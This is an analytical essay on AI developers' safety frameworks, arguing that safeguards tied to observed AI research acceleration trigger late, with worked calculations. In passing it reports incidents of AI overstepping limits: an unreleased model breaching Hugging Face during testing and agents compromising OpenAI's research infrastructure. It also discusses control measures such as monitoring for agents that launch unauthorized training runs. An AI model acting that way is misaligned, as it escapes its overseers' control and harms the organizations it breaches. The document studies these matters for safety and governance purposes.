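# Why observed AI research acceleration is a lagging trigger for safeguards

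## Safety frameworks and the triggers they set for AI research acceleration

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states in advance which AI capabilities or events would call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had one since September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary, but such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

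The core of a framework is a conditional promise that the developer will have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promises not to release a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon without strong safeguards against misuse. The condition in such a promise is the trigger, and the stated safeguards apply once the developer judges that a model or a situation meets it.

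This form suits a field in which people disagree about when capabilities will arrive, because a developer doesn't have to predict the date and needs the safeguard only once the capability exists. But it depends heavily on somebody noticing the capability in time. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

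Most triggers concern harms that a user could commit with a model's help, such as making a weapon or attacking a computer network. A faster AI experiment hurts nobody in itself, but faster research can leave too little time to test each new model and to find and fix its faults, because some of that work takes the same amount of time however fast research moves. For example, a developer that needs six weeks to examine each generation of models can finish before the next one arrives if generations come every twenty weeks, but not if they come every four.

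OpenAI says, roughly, that it tracks what it calls AI self-improvement because new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify and mitigate them, putting human control of the system at risk, among other things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two further reasons. Faster AI research could, by itself, bring on every other threat in the policy very quickly. By that stage, AI systems might also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so the evidence for safety could itself be suspect.

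### Potential, realized and observed acceleration

Research acceleration is an increase in the pace of AI progress caused by using AI to do AI research. It is expressed as a multiple of a baseline, such as the pace of progress in 2024. The term can refer to three different quantities.

Suppose a developer's baseline pace is 10 points a year on some scale of AI capability. It begins internal deployment of a new model, meaning its own staff start using it, perhaps long before the public can. If every team used the model fully and well, the pace would rise to 30 points a year, a potential acceleration of 3×. But some teams barely use it, so the pace rises only to 20 points a year. This is a realized acceleration of 2×, whether or not anyone has measured it. Because a new data center opened in the same period, the company's analysts can confidently attribute only 5 of the 10 extra points to AI,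 so the observed acceleration is 1.5×.

The last step is attribution, which means judging how much of a speedup is due to AI and how much to more compute, more staff or new methods. In this example, the model's capabilities would meet a 2× trigger, and so would the true pace of research if anyone knew it, but the measured pace would not.

Measuring pace also requires a scale. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic maintains a version, AECI, that includes its unreleased models.

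Economists and engineers distinguish leading indicators, which appear before an event, from lagging indicators, which appear only after it has been under way for some time. For example, orders for new machinery rise before a manufacturing recovery, while long-term unemployment falls only after the recovery is under way. A test showing that a model can do a researcher's job is, in principle, a leading indicator of research acceleration, while a rise in the measured pace of progress is a lagging one.

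### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI applies these labels to its own trigger. The April 2025 framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The upper level, "Critical", means fully automated AI research and development, and a model can qualify in either of two ways:

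- The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must be the cause, and the company must be able to sustain the pace for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies a 2024 baseline of about twenty weeks per generation. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, notes that the framework lacks a working definition of a generational improvement, a way to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, and a number for "several months". The framework leaves all three to the company, and each affects when the company would consider the condition met.

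OpenAI has not designated any model Critical in this area, but it has used that level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), it gave the designation to its Astra model, the first to receive it in any category.

That episode also prompted a revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the change as a rewrite.

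Less than three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on how its practices line up with new laws. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, covers safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. None of these documents appears to replace the self-improvement trigger, so the April 2025 wording still seems to apply.

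### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic has reworded its trigger several times. It first added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024. In March 2025, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic 2026), it split that threshold into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that ruling this level out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

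Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) followed two weeks later. It was a complete rewrite with a single threshold for automated research, which would be met when Anthropic determined that a model "could compress" into one year as much progress as AI had made in two years at the pace of 2018–2024. Read literally, the word "could" makes this a trigger on potential acceleration. A model might meet it on the day training ended, before anyone at the company had used it.

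Readers also found the sentence ambiguous because it could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, adopted the first meaning, progress in aggregate capabilities. In a footnote's example, a baseline year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in one year. According to the same footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. For example, researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a free chip to run it on.

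Version 3.1 also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to its research, and replaced "could" with "observe or expect". Under the new wording, the trigger applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic wrote in the log that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is hard to accept for this trigger, which had tested what a model could do and was changed to test what is happening to the company's pace, or what the company forecasts will happen to it.

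Version 3.1 also introduced a second route to the same threshold, which applies if Anthropic's models could substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Like OpenAI's superhuman research scientist indicator, this is a test of capability, so both companies pair a test of capability with a test of pace. The capability test is useful as a leading indicator only if it is met before research accelerates. A model could double the pace of progress while falling well short of replacing an entire research staff, and in that case only the test of pace would detect the acceleration.

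Anthropic left this threshold unchanged in version 3.3 of its policy, from May 2026, but revised it again in version 3.4, effective July 8, making it harder to meet. The doubling must now hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could do so.

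The second baseline can change whether the trigger applies. Suppose a developer's best sustained pace before AI helped was 10 points a year. The easy discoveries have since run out, so it would now manage only 5 without AI, but with AI it manages 10. Its research is going twice as fast as it would without AI, so one could argue that the trigger applied under version 3.1. The trigger does not apply under version 3.4, because 10 is no better than the historical best. Anthropic's stated reason is that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which a steady overall pace does not indicate. The company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

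Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a November 10 amendment to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the technical documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though with some uncertainty, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic therefore met the test of pace before the test of capability.

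The decision also depended on the word "expect." A trigger that allows forecasts can, in principle, apply before any speedup appears in the data. How much earlier depends on the evidence behind the forecasts, and Anthropic's filing describes much of its evidence as coming from lagging indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed the line. By then, the measured pace had nearly doubled.

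### What the triggers switch on

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must protect it with security controls that meet its High standard, which chiefly guards against theft. OpenAI treats this level as a time to prepare, and wants to have made significant progress on large investments in safety research, operations and security before a model becomes Critical.

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong commitment, but the halt lasts only until the company has written down a standard and, presumably, met it. The cybersecurity category has nearly the same clause, so OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how it works in practice. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy,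 and kept its largest planned run on hold. It let some Astra training and evaluation continue under the strictest security, while many other Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to hardened systems. It then prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. Such a halt delays development by weeks or months, and the delay is most useful if it comes before the company has trained the model.

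Anthropic once made a similar promise. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic ended that commitment in Version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

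What it plans to do alone at the automated research threshold is mostly about watching and reporting. Anthropic lists the following:

- ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, AI systems included;
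- systematic assessments of how Claude behaves and what it is inclined to do, with tests of the auditing methods themselves;
- an internal team better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty program together;
- published Risk Reports on all of this, which at least one independent outside expert must review.

Some of this was under way well before November. The security projects had started by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the work on finding weaknesses as complete on October 6, so the trigger did not determine when these items began. The trigger has more effect on external review, because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers the model and omits information important to judging the risk.

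The threshold also triggers a conditional promise to delay development. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider pausing but has not promised to.

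The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. They call for a developer at this threshold to publish a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should show the same for malicious employees, including the chief executive. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly level 4 on the research organization RAND's five-level scale. Of the published risk arguments, these would most directly address the concern about pace, but no developer has unconditionally committed to providing them.

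Outside researchers have proposed a shorter list of safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) sets out four for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. It says developers should keep a thorough understanding of the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. They should be able to detect internal AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, such as by starting training runs without permission. They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges. They should also protect the software that automates their research from theft by insiders or outsiders.

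Much of this overlaps with Anthropic's plans for logging and security. Neither company includes telling a government among the measures its research trigger activates. Like the frameworks, the proposal depends on timing, because someone must still decide when acceleration has become significant.

*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development, in addition to measures against releasing dangerous models.

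### The argument in four premises

The main complaint in the forum critique of OpenAI's red line is that it "fires too late." The same complaint applies to any trigger that requires observed acceleration, at OpenAI or elsewhere. The argument behind it has four premises.

1. **A speedup takes months to show.** After a developer finishes a capable model, its staff must learn to use it, their research must speed up, the faster research must produce results, and analysts must attribute the gain to AI. Only then can the developer observe the acceleration.
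2. **Development continues in the meantime.** The developer puts the faster research into its next model, which may be in training or already complete by the time the trigger applies.
3. **Adoption affects the date.** Two developers with equally capable models will observe a given speedup at different times if one uses its model throughout its research and the other holds back. A decision about how staff work is then also a decision about when safeguards begin.
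4. **Measurement affects the date.** A developer that does not track its pace of progress, or cannot separate AI's share from that of compute and staff, has no observed acceleration to report, however large the realized acceleration may be. Its safeguards need not begin at all.

The first two premises imply that safeguards tied to observed acceleration may arrive too late for the model that most needed them. The other two imply that the developer has considerable influence over how late they arrive. Those who accept all four premises conclude that a safety framework should tie safeguards to something that comes earlier, such as how much a model could accelerate research.

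## The steps between a capable model and faster research

The premise that a speedup takes months to show is partly about how research organizations work. The table lists six steps from one finished model to a better one.

| Step | What can delay it | How far AI shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get access to the model | Safety tests, security restrictions | Slightly |
| They learn what to delegate | Trial and error, time spent checking results | Partly: a better model needs less checking |
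| Teams rebuild tools and workflows | Engineering time, systems that AI can't yet use | A lot: AI can write much of the software |
| Researchers write more code and run more experiments | Scarce chips | A lot for code, much less for chip time |
| Some ideas prove good | Human judgment, the need for large-scale tests | Little so far |
| The developer merges them into a training run | The schedule and length of training | Partly: AI can watch runs and find bugs |

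The steps overlap. A researcher might use a model on the day it becomes available to fix a bug that would otherwise have taken all afternoon, which is already a tiny realized acceleration. A new training method that the same researcher tries that week may take half a year to reach a finished model. Research can therefore be faster for some time before a scale such as the ECI shows any change, because the ECI scores models and only the last step produces a new one.

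### Getting access and learning what to delegate

Researchers can get access quickly, but security restrictions can delay it and slow the experiments that follow. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September 6 report on AI use among its own researchers, describes a recent case. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training software in sealed-off environments, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows to the restrictions.

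OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security systems on August 7. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Restrictions like these can delay work on the most capable model while barely changing total research computing.

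Learning what to delegate is harder because agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are much better at some kinds of work than others. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That describes the system at its best. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, of November 18, gives a success rate for agents. They finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

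Agents' success rates vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

A simple calculation shows why these rates matter so much for adoption. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, writing instructions for an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes, and a failed attempt is useless. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves an average of about one minute (0.23 × 180 − 40). At 46% it saves 43 minutes, nearly a quarter of the three hours. At 79% it saves 102 minutes, and at 25% only 5. On these assumptions, delegating such tasks was barely worthwhile in March. By November it was clearly worthwhile, but only for a researcher who had worked out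 which tasks agents do well.

Some of the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect that learning. The rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it rises both when models improve and when researchers stop delegating the kinds of task that agents fail. The rise could also understate the improvement in models if researchers responded by delegating harder tasks of the same length.

Longer tasks still need supervision. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher running several agents at once therefore has to monitor them all, which limits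 how many are worth running.

### Rebuilding tools and workflows

An agent that can only suggest code in a chat window saves a researcher some typing. To take over a whole task, an agent needs access to the systems where research happens, such as the shared code, the software that assigns chips to experiments and the records of past training runs. Somebody has to connect the agent to these systems and decide what it may do without asking for approval.

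OpenAI was still at this stage early in 2026. gu-log's blog post *Inside OpenAI* (2026) retells a February account by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, in which some engineers had basically stopped writing code themselves in December and the company was partway through making agents its primary workforce. Some individuals had therefore changed how they worked at least two months before the company as a whole had.

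Agents can also speed up this step, because much of the work is programming and troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them so that it could work on improving its systems. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. A researcher who would have waited for a specialist can now often get an experiment running again at once.

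### How quickly OpenAI's researchers took up agents

The September report gives the clearest published picture of adoption inside an AI developer. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI calculates this at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. The figure therefore indicates how much researchers use agents, and the company's own costs may be quite different.

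Use is very uneven. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times as much as the median. By November, according to Udinmwen, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. Part of the gap probably reflects different jobs, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that many staff used agents much less fully than the heaviest users did.

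OpenAI also reports that before June 2026, agents across its research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That figure includes the hours of "subagents" that other agents start, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Researchers reach such totals by running agents in parallel, and OpenAI reports that a growing number run four or more at once.

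These dates give a rough idea of the delay. If the models of December 2025 could already write most of an engineer's code, at least five months passed before agents ran for as many hours as people worked. That probably overestimates how long adoption takes, because the models also improved, and researchers who used agents heavily in August had better ones than their colleagues had in January. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to track how much its staff used a single model from the day they received it, or at least compare how quickly they adopted successive models.

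### Why activity runs ahead of progress

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the 3.1 figure does not mean research is going three or four times as fast, because it counts running time and leaves out discoveries, improvements to models and the productivity of researchers. OpenAI's November report likewise lists agent use under "inputs", separately from "outputs" such as experiments and the company's own version of the ECI.

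An agent-hour isn't a good unit of work, because an agent may spend an hour on an approach that fails, or do in an hour what would take a person four. The ratio could therefore overstate or understate how much useful labor agents add.

Spending on agents has a similar problem. METR (2026) finds that agents currently achieve more than people for the same money on small budgets and less on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. A researcher who uses $7,000 worth of agents a day is therefore unlikely to get ten times as much from them as one who uses $700. METR expects this pattern to end at some point, and notes that if it ended across all frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

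As models reduce the effort that work takes, people also take on less valuable work. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI tells business customers that more capable models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that once took too much specialist time. The same presumably applies in a laboratory. When an extra experiment takes ten minutes of a researcher's attention instead of two days, it makes sense to run experiments that are much less likely to find anything, so the number of experiments can rise far more than the number of discoveries.

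Even useful work can be held up by a slower step in the research process. OpenAI describes AI research as a sequence in which people design an improvement, write tests of a model's performance, build the infrastructure to try the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can constrain the whole process. The company also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort as agents take over the rest.

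By Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose that coding and setting up experiments take up 60% of the time it takes to get from an idea to a training run, and that choosing ideas, waiting for chips and interpreting results take up the other 40%. If agents make the coding and setup five times as fast, the whole process takes 0.6 ÷ 5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of its former time, a speedup of about 1.9×. Even if agents did the coding and setup instantly, the speedup would be only 2.5×. To go further, the developer would have to speed up the choosing, waiting or interpreting.

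So far, agents do much more in some parts of the process than in others. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This measure probably understates any influence agents have on planning, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

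The same pattern appears in other sciences. *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, divides the production of scientific knowledge into stages and finds that AI helps much more with some than others. Design tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, bring strong gains, while tools for generating research questions have subtler benefits. According to the paper, human judgment is indispensable where data are sparse and researchers must weigh trade-offs or come up with explanations.

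Chip supply is the other main constraint, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The company's computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the recent rise in experiments per researcher is due to agents.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, similarly finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that there is no significant acceleration from end to end. OpenAI's staff are more positive. The company wrote in September that its data fit a widespread impression among staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, though it didn't expect overall progress to keep pace with measures such as code and experiments. In November, it still described people as central to AI development.

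Across the industry, by contrast, the highest score on the ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The rate didn't change as OpenAI's researchers went from modest to heavy use of agents. One explanation is that the agents had little effect on progress. Another is that their effect hadn't shown up yet, since much of the work behind the models released by the summer came before agents ran for as many hours as people worked. Either explanation would fit a straight line for a while.

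### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

A powerful technology can spread for years before productivity rises. The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began supplying electricity to American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, and the great surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

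David's explanation concerns how factories were organized. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners who adopted electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which brought limited gains. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. But that meant redesigning the factory, and owners had little reason to do so while the old one still worked.

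Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this kind of delay into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to invest in things that national accounts largely miss, such as new processes, staff skills and custom software. In the early years, staff spend time creating these assets, which statisticians don't count as output, so measured productivity growth understates true growth. Later, the assets help produce goods that statisticians do count, and measured growth overstates true growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

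The same thing could happen inside an AI developer. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and asks 15 of them to spend three months connecting agents to its systems. The other 85 work 10% faster with the agents they already have, so the laboratory does the work of 85 × 1.1 = 93.5 researchers, and its measured pace falls by 6.5%. When the tools are ready, all 100 work 50% faster, and the laboratory does the work of 150. An analyst who looked only at the pace would report a slowdown while the laboratory was preparing for its largest speedup. For a trigger based on observed acceleration, this is worse than an ordinary delay because the measured pace falls before it rises.

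OpenAI shows little sign of such a dip. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. More computing power may have hidden a small dip, but a large or long one seems unlikely. The main lesson of electrification for the first premise is that gains from a technology depend on reorganizing work around it, and the time this takes varies widely. American factories needed about forty years, while OpenAI's researchers changed much of their daily work in about eight months.

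### Whether agents are shortening the delay

Someone who doubts the first premise can therefore argue that the comparison with electrification exaggerates the problem. A factory owner needed a new building, whereas a researcher can give an agent instructions in ordinary English. Developers have to do most of the reorganizing only once, because they can often put a better model into the same tools the day it arrives, and staff who have already learned to delegate have little to relearn.

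In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI looked at how much human work each request to an agent would replace. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who had made a request that would take a person more than 30 minutes rose to 80.6%, and the share who had made one that would take more than an hour rose to 70.2%. Requests that would take more than eight hours started from a low base and grew fastest. By June, users at the 99th percentile inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, writes that this way of working took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did nearly everywhere. If so many organizations changed at about the same time, the most likely cause is that the models had become good enough. This suggests that the need to reorganize didn't hold most of them back for long.

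The objection is largely right about the early steps. A developer that has already been through one round of adoption could plausibly put its next model to heavy use within weeks. The delay may grow again if that model can do a new kind of work. If an agent could plan research well, for instance, the developer would need to decide who approves its plans and how to check them, and experience with delegating code wouldn't settle that. OpenAI's median researcher was also still far behind its heaviest users in August, after agents had been available for most of a year.

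But faster adoption does much less to shorten the later steps. Suppose adoption takes five months, testing the resulting ideas takes three, and training and evaluating a model that includes them takes another three. Cutting adoption to two weeks would reduce the time before the gain appears in a finished model from eleven months to about six and a half. The later steps can shrink too, especially for improvements to reinforcement learning, which a developer can apply to an existing model without training a new one from scratch. OpenAI's o3 followed o1 by only four months, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates. But large experiments and training runs still need a certain amount of chip time, which agents can't reduce just by writing code faster.

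The first premise therefore still holds, but for a different reason than the history of electricity suggests. The months of delay increasingly come from the time it takes to turn faster research into a better model, rather than from staff learning to use a model. This makes the delay a harder problem for a trigger based on observed acceleration. Slow adoption keeps research at its old pace for much of the delay, but when adoption takes only weeks, research speeds up almost at once and nearly all of the remaining delay passes with faster research already under way.

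## How much progress passes before the trigger is met

Even after a developer's finished models begin to improve faster, a trigger based on observed acceleration doesn't apply until the developer has seen enough of the faster progress to satisfy its wording. The length of this delay depends on the wording, how sharply the pace has risen and how noisy the measurements are. It adds to the months between faster research and a better model.

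### The simplest case

Suppose a trigger requires k times the baseline amount of progress within the most recent W months. For "two years of progress in one year", k is 2 and W is 12. A baseline month is the amount of progress made in one month at the ordinary pace. Suppose also that the pace suddenly jumps from 1 to s baseline months per calendar month and stays there.

After t months, the window covers t months at the new pace and W − t months at the old one. It therefore holds st + (W − t) months of progress, or W + (s − 1)t. The trigger applies when this reaches kW, which happens at

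t = (k − 1)W / (s − 1).

When the trigger is met, the developer has made s × t months of progress since the jump, which equals s(k − 1)W / (s − 1). For a trigger of two years of progress in one year, the results are as follows.

| New pace | Months until the trigger applies | Progress since the jump, in baseline months |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 | 24 |
| 3× | 6 | 18 |
| 5× | 3 | 15 |

A sharper jump in pace shortens the wait a lot but reduces the progress made in the meantime only a little, and never below (k − 1)W, which is 12 months here. This is because the trigger is met only once the developer has made 12 months' more progress than it would have made at the baseline pace. At 100 times the baseline pace, the trigger would be met in about four days, during which the developer would make just over 12 months of progress.

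Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro, released 17 months later, scores 154. If a developer's pace tripled from the recent rate, it would gain roughly the same 24 points before the trigger applied.

The formula works only if s is at least k. A developer whose pace rose to 1.9× and stayed there would make 5.7 years of progress in three years without meeting a 2× trigger.

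The analysis above reads the wording literally, as requiring a completed year of data, but other readings are possible. The definition of a doubled rate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) may only describe how fast progress is, and the company can also act on a rate it expects. In practice, Anthropic fits lines to its models' scores, so the table shows how much progress would pass while waiting for a full year of data and doesn't describe the company's procedure.

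The formula also shows how much the second baseline in version 3.4 could matter. Suppose a developer's best sustained pace before AI helped was 1.5 times what its pace today would be without AI. Doubling that pace means three times today's unaided pace, so k is 3. If the pace then jumps to 5×, the trigger applies after six months, during which the developer makes 30 months of progress, twice as much as in the table.

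### OpenAI's fivefold pace

OpenAI's lagging indicator is a fivefold pace kept up "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress at the earlier pace pass before the indicator is met. At OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, those six months produce six or seven generations of models.

The formula gives the same 30 months for a jump to exactly 5×, with k = 5 and W = 6. For larger jumps, the wording of the trigger matters more. If OpenAI counted total progress over the last six months, a jump to 10× would meet the trigger in under three months, after 27 months of progress. If the faster pace had to hold for six full months, 60 months of progress would pass first. And if "sustainably" means only that OpenAI believes it could keep up the pace, the trigger might be met after a single four-week generation, or about five months of progress.

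*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum critique of this trigger, estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would pass before the trigger is met. It assumes that "several months" means six, and that the pace jumps straight from 1× to 5× and then rises no further. Six months at 5× is two and a half years of progress, so the critique has rounded up. It acknowledges that an immediate jump is a generous assumption. If the pace took six months to climb steadily from 1× to 5×, it would average 3× during the climb and add another 18 months of progress, for a total of four years. In the critique's own scenario, six of the 30 months of progress would have happened anyway, and AI is responsible for the other 24.

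The terms that the critique says are undefined greatly affect these numbers. If "several" means three months instead of six, the progress halves to 15 months, and if it means nine, the progress rises to 45. The missing definition of a generational improvement matters at least as much, because a company that counted only large improvements as generations would find fewer of them in the same six months and so measure a slower pace.

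One suggestion in the critique is that OpenAI could commit to a specific measure, such as METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the critique, it currently doubles about every 3.5 months. At five times that pace, it would double every three weeks and grow about 380-fold in six months, from one day of work to more than a year. Evaluators would struggle to write enough tasks of that length, let alone time people doing them. A precise definition would help, but it wouldn't by itself make such fast progress measurable.

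The critique also argues that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take to double in efficiency. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even with an interval this wide, noise alone would usually make two independent estimates differ by a factor of no more than about 2.3. A fivefold change would probably stand out, unless analysts had only a few months of data on it or most of the gain came from later stages of training, which the critique says are harder to measure. A doubling might well go undetected, so the measurement objection is more serious for Anthropic's 2× trigger than for OpenAI's 5× trigger, although OpenAI's lets more progress pass.

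### Telling a faster pace from noise

The calculations so far assume that a developer can read its pace off a scale without error. In reality it has a handful of models, each with an uncertain score, and it estimates the pace by fitting a straight line through them. The slope of the line is the pace. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake in it, is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

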